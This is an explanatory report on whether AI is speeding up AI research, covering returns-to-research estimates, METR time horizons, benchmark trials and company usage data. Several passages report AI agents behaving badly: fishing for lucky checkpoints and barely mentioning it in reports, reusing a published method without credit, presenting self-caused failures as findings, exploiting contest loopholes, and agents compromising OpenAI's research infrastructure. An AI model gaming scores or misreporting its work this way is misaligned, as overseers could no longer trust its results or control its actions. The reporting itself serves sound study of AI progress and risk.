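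The same method gives very different values of r for other fields, about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and 0.14 to 0.22 for corn yields. Because r varies so much between fields, an estimate for AI has to come from data on AI, or at least on software.

### Estimates for software

The simplest calculation needs only two growth rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example for computer algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year. Eth and Davidson estimated the growth in effort from American figures for 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs grew 12-fold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold. These increases work out at around 7 percent a year, so

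r = 28% ÷ 7% = 4

The 7 percent figure is a poor measure of effort because most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm. Eth and Davidson themselves recommend "an especially large grain of salt".

Researchers with more detailed records can fit Jones's equation to them statistically. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They measured its progress by how much less computing power it needed to play equally well, and estimated r at 0.83. All three worked at Epoch AI, the research group that made most of the other estimates in the table. Any range after a central value runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

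| Field | Data | Method | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | Computing power Stockfish needed, 2013–2024 | Statistical fit | 0.83 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI, from Forethought) | Training efficiency and number of researchers, 2012–2022 | Statistical fit | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI, 2025) | Training efficiency and number of papers | Statistical fit | 1.26 |
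| Learning by trial and error (Epoch AI, from Forethought) | Amount of data needed to learn | Statistical fit | 1.6 |
| Language models (Epoch AI, 2025) | Training efficiency and number of papers | Statistical fit | 1.89 |
| Language models (Epoch AI, 2025) | Training efficiency, and OpenAI's staff and computing power | Ratio of growth rates | 0.96 |
| Algorithms in general (Forethought) | Efficiency, and American jobs and degrees | Ratio of growth rates | About 4 |

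Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency of language models is also close to 1. The statistical fits may be less reliable than they look. Erdil and colleagues warn that often no measure of research effort explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming effort made no difference.

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 while computing power keeps growing, and between 0.5 and 2 if it stops growing. Suppose AI takes over the research and the first doubling of software quality takes a month. In their model, ten doublings would take just over three months if r stayed at 2, and ten months if it stayed at 1. If r stayed at 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and ten would take 85 years. A range from 0.5 to 2 therefore doesn't settle whether progress would speed up.

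Forethought calculates that even with an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### Biases in the estimates

Most of these estimates credit all progress to researchers, although computing power was growing too. At OpenAI, for example, Epoch AI's figures show that staff doubled about 1.2 times a year between 2022 and 2025, and computing power about 1.9 times. Estimates suggest that the efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times a year. If only staff count, r is 1.6 divided by 1.2, or about 1.3. But Epoch AI's researchers guess that computing power made up two-thirds of research spending. If staff and computing power count in proportion to their cost, total effort doubled about 1.7 times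 a year, and r falls to 0.96.

In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of chips stops growing. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is 1, then only the third of effort that comes from researchers can still grow. The r of 0.96 falls to 0.32, and even the 1.89 falls to 0.63. This bias makes estimates of r too high, perhaps by a factor of three. The correction would be smaller if researchers could easily make up for missing computing power, but Whitfill and Wu's data were too weak to show whether they can.

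Some improvements also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of computing power researchers used in 2017, the gap was about 77 times. By contrast, changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, seemed to help about equally at every scale.

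Cunningham and colleagues cite the same researchers' estimate that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the same growth in effort produced both, r is less than half as high for small models. Past growth in efficiency may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. Beyond that limit, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but these would be of no use until the company bought more chips.

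However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. They had little reason to look for methods that keep improving small models, but AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that university laboratories, which have few chips, already do so to some extent. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is a good reason to lower r, but how much to lower it depends on whether such methods exist.

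Counts of papers, authors or employees can bias r in either direction. A count that is too narrow usually makes r look too low, because a new field or company grows quickly from a small base. For Moore's law, for example, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew 347-fold if they counted only Intel, which accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Using the Intel-only figure would lower r from about 5 to about 2.6.

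Similarly, a count of papers on language leaves out the research behind ideas borrowed from other fields. The transformer, for instance, uses a type of connection between layers that came from image recognition. If research in those fields grew more slowly than language research, including it would raise the estimate of r. If the average ability of researchers fell as the field expanded, correcting for that would also raise the estimate, because true effort would have grown less than the number of people. If researchers became more productive in ways that a count doesn't capture, the estimate would be too high.

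Counting gains made after initial training would instead raise estimates of r. Most efficiency estimates cover only the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out later training, better instructions and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought reports that a single improvement of this kind often helps as much as using five times the computing power in training, at least in particular fields, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times. Eth and Davidson think including such gains might double r, and counting entirely new abilities might double it again.

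Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of total efficiency growth that try to include improvements made after initial training. One is 3.5-fold a year and the other is tenfold, compared with threefold for initial training alone. Assuming the same growth in effort, the lower estimate would raise r by 14 percent and the higher one would slightly more than double it.

The upward and downward corrections are similar in size. Dividing by three for the fixed stock of chips and then doubling for later improvements would lower the higher language-model estimate from 1.89 to about 1.3 and the lower one from 0.96 to about 0.6. The historical record is therefore compatible with an acceleration, but it doesn't show that one is more likely than not.

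### How Cunningham and colleagues reached 15 and 9 percent

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That figure depends on two others. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. They also find, using Epoch AI's data on many models, that 1 percent more computing power for training goes with an increase of about 0.065 points on the index, and they assume that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms has the same effect.

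Now suppose that research effort rises by 1 percent. With an r of 1, algorithms eventually become 1 percent more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by another 1 percent. A full point must therefore be worth

1% ÷ 0.065 = about 15%

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer version had made its research 15 percent more productive.

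Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the actual gain was 9 percent per point. They started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assumed that AI made engineers no faster then, because the available studies were inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. Meeting the threshold would have required at least a ninefold increase.

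Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. At 9 percent per point, each improvement would produce a little under 60 percent of the extra research effort needed for another equal improvement. In the long run, this feedback would more than double the progress that came from adding people and chips, though progress would not keep accelerating unless more were added.

### How fragile the two numbers are

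Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the threshold for each published estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, initial training) | 0.37 | Over 40% |
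| 2.5-fold (largest models, initial training) | 0.83 | About 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1 | About 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all improvements) | 1.14 | About 13% |
| 10-fold (all improvements) | 2.1 | About 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows the initial share, so the effect on total effort is unclear.

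The 9 percent estimate is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found increases of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, so making them four times as productive doesn't make the whole company four times as productive. The estimate also combines data on different models, since the engineers' estimate comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the lead of Claude Opus 4.8 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

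However, the gain per point may now be higher than its average. If it had climbed steadily from zero and averaged 9 percent, it would now be about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe it is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The nine economists' conclusion that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026 seems more likely right than wrong, because the main errors in the 9 percent figure make it too high. The conclusion gives little indication of how soon the threshold might be crossed. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR that the calibration was "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

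### Data and experiments that would help

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train each model since 2024. This would show how fast algorithms are improving, which is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Companies could also provide a much better measure of the growth in research effort than outsiders can, by releasing separate figures for researchers and engineers, and for spending on staff, data, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend running AI for their own research.

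They also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI. That share would be more informative than engineers' opinions about their own speed, but companies would need a consistent way to assign credit when people and AI work together.

A company could measure the gain per point directly with a randomised trial, giving some researchers its newest model and others an older one, then comparing what they achieve. A small trial probably couldn't detect the difference between models only one point apart. But if the models were five points apart, a gain of 15 percent per point would double productivity, while a gain of 9 percent per point would raise it by about 54 percent. The trial would have to measure completed research, because faster coding may only leave people waiting longer for experiments.

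Other experiments could separate the causes of past progress. To find out how much came from better data, researchers could train old and new algorithms on the same data, and then one algorithm on both the old and new data. Repeating the comparison at several scales would show which gains are still available with a fixed stock of chips.

Universities and independent groups can run the smaller versions of these tests. Checking whether the results hold for the largest models requires training runs of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Forethought suggests that those companies measure their software progress continuously and report it to trusted outsiders, so that people have some warning if it starts to accelerate.

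## Controlled tests of AI on research and programming work

Controlled tests give more direct evidence than past growth rates of how well AI can do research, because they set a fixed task and compare AI's work with a skilled person's, or compare people working with and without AI. By late 2026, AI was far better than people at raising a program's score on a fixed measure, but much weaker when a project needed a new idea or a judgement about which results mattered.

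### The length of task AI can complete

To calculate a time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, METR first needs to know how long the tasks take people. It pays people with relevant experience to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times it can't collect. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, which mostly involve programming, machine learning and computer security. METR fits a curve to each model's results, assuming that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

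chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

The exponent k determines how steeply the curve falls. When a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, the AI's chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon can't do 16-hour tasks reliably. If the time horizon is one hour and k is 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task, 20 percent on a four-hour task and 11 percent on an eight-hour task.

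METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. The time horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and about 6.9-fold at the faster one. The last two figures in the table come from Anthropic, which cites METR's measurements.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
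|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

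Part of the faster growth since 2023 comes from the change in the set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, though the models had not changed.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The new set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The best models now fail too few tasks for METR to measure their 50 percent time horizon precisely, and it could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that growth up to 2025 implied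 a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close to that or passed it in April.

The human times in METR's test also come from people who are new to the code. In a small comparison on its own software, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular programmers to fix the same problems. At that ratio, a 16-hour task might take a programmer who already knows the code one to three hours.

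### Programming with and without AI

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had reduced their time by 20 percent.

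The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it was measured with early-2025 tools and among people who knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The mistaken beliefs still matter, because most estimates of how much AI raises productivity inside companies rely on what staff report.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4 percent faster. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the work for which AI was most useful. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. This problem will get worse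 as AI improves, unless researchers can find people willing to work without it.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic marking, avoid this problem but can make AI look more useful than it is. In SWE-bench, a model receives an open-source project and a real bug report, and succeeds if its change to the code passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from a few percent to nearly the maximum in two years. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed AI changes that had passed and would have rejected about half. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions as the reasons.

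METR adjusted for the strictness of the maintainers, who also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had originally accepted. But the models it tested were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a person would. A rejected change can still save time if a programmer can fix it in a few minutes. The study is better evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much finished work AI produces than that AI can't write acceptable code.

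### Improving a program against a fixed score

The first tests of AI on research work used tasks with a clear score. *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that METR built in 2024. People and AI agents received the same starting solution, between one and six AI chips, and a way to score their progress. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents, because they made better use of the extra time.

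Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar problem. The model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible, and the code must still pass checks that it works correctly. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

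The result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and its engineers have presumably already removed the worst inefficiencies from the code they use every day. The test also runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week.

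Other scored tests have given similar results on AI chips. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a kernel (a low-level program that tells a chip how to do its calculations) that ran 18.7 times as fast as an already optimised version. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a 14.4-fold speedup and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 a 4.3-fold one. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition system as quickly as possible, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 gained speed mostly by shortening the training schedule. Fable made deeper changes but also exploited loopholes in the rules.

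In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same problem often got stuck at very different scores and stayed there even with considerably more computing power. Each run kept returning to a narrow group of related ideas. To fix this, Papailiopoulos periodically copied the agent's files into several new runs, cleared its conversation history, and continued with whichever run then scored highest. Across 13 research and engineering problems, this improved the average score by 66 percent over a single run that used the same computing power. At least some of the trouble agents have with long projects therefore comes from how people run them, and tests that use a single run may understate what a model can do.

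### Projects that need a new idea

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. The agents had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 percent and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80 percent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 percent would close half of the gap.

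Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with one another, and the computing cost about $18,000. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent that can check its score repeatedly can try many ideas, but it may end up with a method that works only on the test.

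Epoch AI got a much worse result from a similar project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Sol's method, which seems to have been copied from earlier ones, produced 35 percent of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

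Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs so that some would look like progress by chance. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned this only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention it. A company using these agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time they saved.

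Newer models failed to match the paper's results even though they had probably been trained on it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published technique without acknowledging it. So even with the right idea, the models must have had difficulty carrying it out.

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, sets a higher standard than Anthropic's project did. It compared the models' work with a technique that had already succeeded, while Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week. The models couldn't reproduce a good human result, but an average researcher might have failed too. Many human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail, and nobody has given human researchers the same problem with the same computing power.

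Research that has no obvious score is harder to grade. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on the *AI as Normal Technology* website, describes an alternative test in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. In the first two cases, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research itself. Two cases are very few, and authors may mark down an approach because it differs from their own.

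Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) reports similar results from a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. The agents were good at finding errors, as long as they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that their research was rigorous but still needed human guidance. Maier adds that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected their own errors before publishing a study. This contrasts with the inflated reports in InnovationEval, perhaps because these agents had no single score to raise.

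### Judging ideas and results

Anthropic tried to test research judgement separately. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time.

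These were all moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that newer models give better advice than older ones. It doesn't show that following Claude's advice would improve a project, because researchers can't know in advance whether their own choice is a good one.

Using an AI as the judge adds another problem. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, who themselves favoured ideas that resembled their own. However, a fairly small model became nearly as consistent as human reviewers after training on the scientists' ratings. At least some scientific taste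 therefore seems learnable, though the training took 25,139 sets of ratings.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reported trials on three tasks, and the models failed all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have started again. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the test to five kinds of work, including planning research and designing graphics. The researchers used the standards they apply to employees and counted the share of requirements each model met. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent in October.

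A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI could do 65 percent of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the models' output so tightly that 22 percent of runs gave no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. This would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion, however good the rest of the work was.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about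 Anthropic's use of Claude as a judge.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The difference between the two leading models is more surprising, because they have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation assumes that each point on that index brings a similar gain in research productivity, but models with nearly equal scores can evidently differ greatly in usefulness.

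### Why the results differ so much

As in chess and mathematics, AI does best where it can quickly check whether it has succeeded. An agent trying to invent a training technique may have to train a model for hours to test one idea, and luck affects the result. It therefore gets fewer attempts, and learns less from each, than an agent trying to speed up a program.

A 16-hour task in METR's test comes with instructions and a clear way to check the result, whereas a project of the same length at Epoch AI may involve finding the relevant background, deciding what to measure and noticing when something has gone wrong. Longer projects usually require more of these judgments, and a mistake in one can spoil all the later work. Time horizons could therefore keep growing without AI becoming equally good at running a research project.

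In nearly all these tests, people also chose the problem. Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. InnovationEval is evidence against this argument, because the models failed to match a fairly ordinary advance, a better training technique, even with a clear goal and, in some cases, knowledge of the answer. But Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse on the same test a year earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

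## What AI companies report about AI doing their research

Most controlled tests use problems chosen in advance. AI companies can also observe how AI is used in their own research, where staff give it whatever needs doing that day. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this in 2026, and Google has started to. The companies decide which figures to release, and each benefits if customers and investors think its AI is ahead.

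### Code and output at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

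Staff put the gain at about half that. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower". It could be much lower, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report, was of little use as evidence of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

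Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without Claude, Anthropic would not have made these fixes, so they are a real benefit but did not save four years of research.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a programming session without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. In one session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. However, another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, and the success rate can also rise because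 staff learn which problems to delegate.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work.

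Spending also rose quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 a day according to a second report in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that tries the same fix forty times increases both the hours and the spending.

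*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a model after training. If a project needed one task of each type, and success at one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both without help about 20 percent of the time.

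People also contribute to many of the successes. Over the six months before the September report, staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so the true success rate is lower than the reported one if agents fail more often on those tasks.

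OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, using a classification from Epoch AI. Use of agents grew in all six between January and August 2026, and writing code remained a major part of their work. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, but the finding is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

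Other signs of change don't depend on an AI judge. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

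Google has published less. The technology writer Ramez Naam found some internal data in its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used this data to estimate the length of real tasks that Google's AI completes 80 percent of the time. Naam's ratios imply about 9 minutes for Google and 12 minutes for OpenAI.

Safety problems can interrupt this work. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. The restrictions therefore slowed work on the most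 capable model much more than OpenAI's research as a whole.

### More code and faster progress

If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant lets the researcher finish at most twice as many projects, as in the earlier example of the 100-day project. If each project needs as much code as before, the amount of code the researcher produces also at most doubles.

An eightfold increase in code must therefore have other causes. AI may also speed up the rest of the work. The new code may be longer than it needs to be, or do things that were not worth a person's time. Anthropic reports that review has become a bottleneck because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company has since given Claude part of the reviewing. In a retrospective test, Claude's automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

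Even a researcher who really does produce four times as much may have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research compute here means the computing power used to test ideas. The table shows how, according to the equation, the pace changes when AI makes each researcher more productive.

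| Researchers' productivity | Pace with the same research compute | Pace with twice the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 4.3 times |

If Anthropic's staff are right that they produce four times as much, progress would be slightly more than twice as fast. With the multiplier of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers reported in METR's survey, progress would be only 20 to 50 percent faster. The equation also assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can't, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the middle column would show no gain.

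### Whether AI is improving faster

A more direct approach is to ask whether each company's models are getting better more quickly. Researchers often use the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. No single benchmark works for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

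expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The number s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and s that best match all the published scores. The fit can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

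The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November described this as faster than the earlier trend, at which a five-point gain would take a little over four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record soon afterwards. Scores have always risen in jumps when companies release new models, so two strong models in one month only suggest that progress has sped up.

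METR had much better data for one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training and staffing. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI but did not pay for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare the pace of improvement with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and rely mainly on Anthropic's own version of the index.

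| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's index may have underrated the company's older models, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. The other is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including their models would hide some of Anthropic's real progress.

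AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work are also a reason for caution, because two models with nearly equal index scores performed very differently.

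Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, could explain progress across the public models. That explanation fails when Anthropic's internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A faster trend is more likely to continue than a single jump, which might come from one unusually large model and never be repeated.

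### What Anthropic withheld

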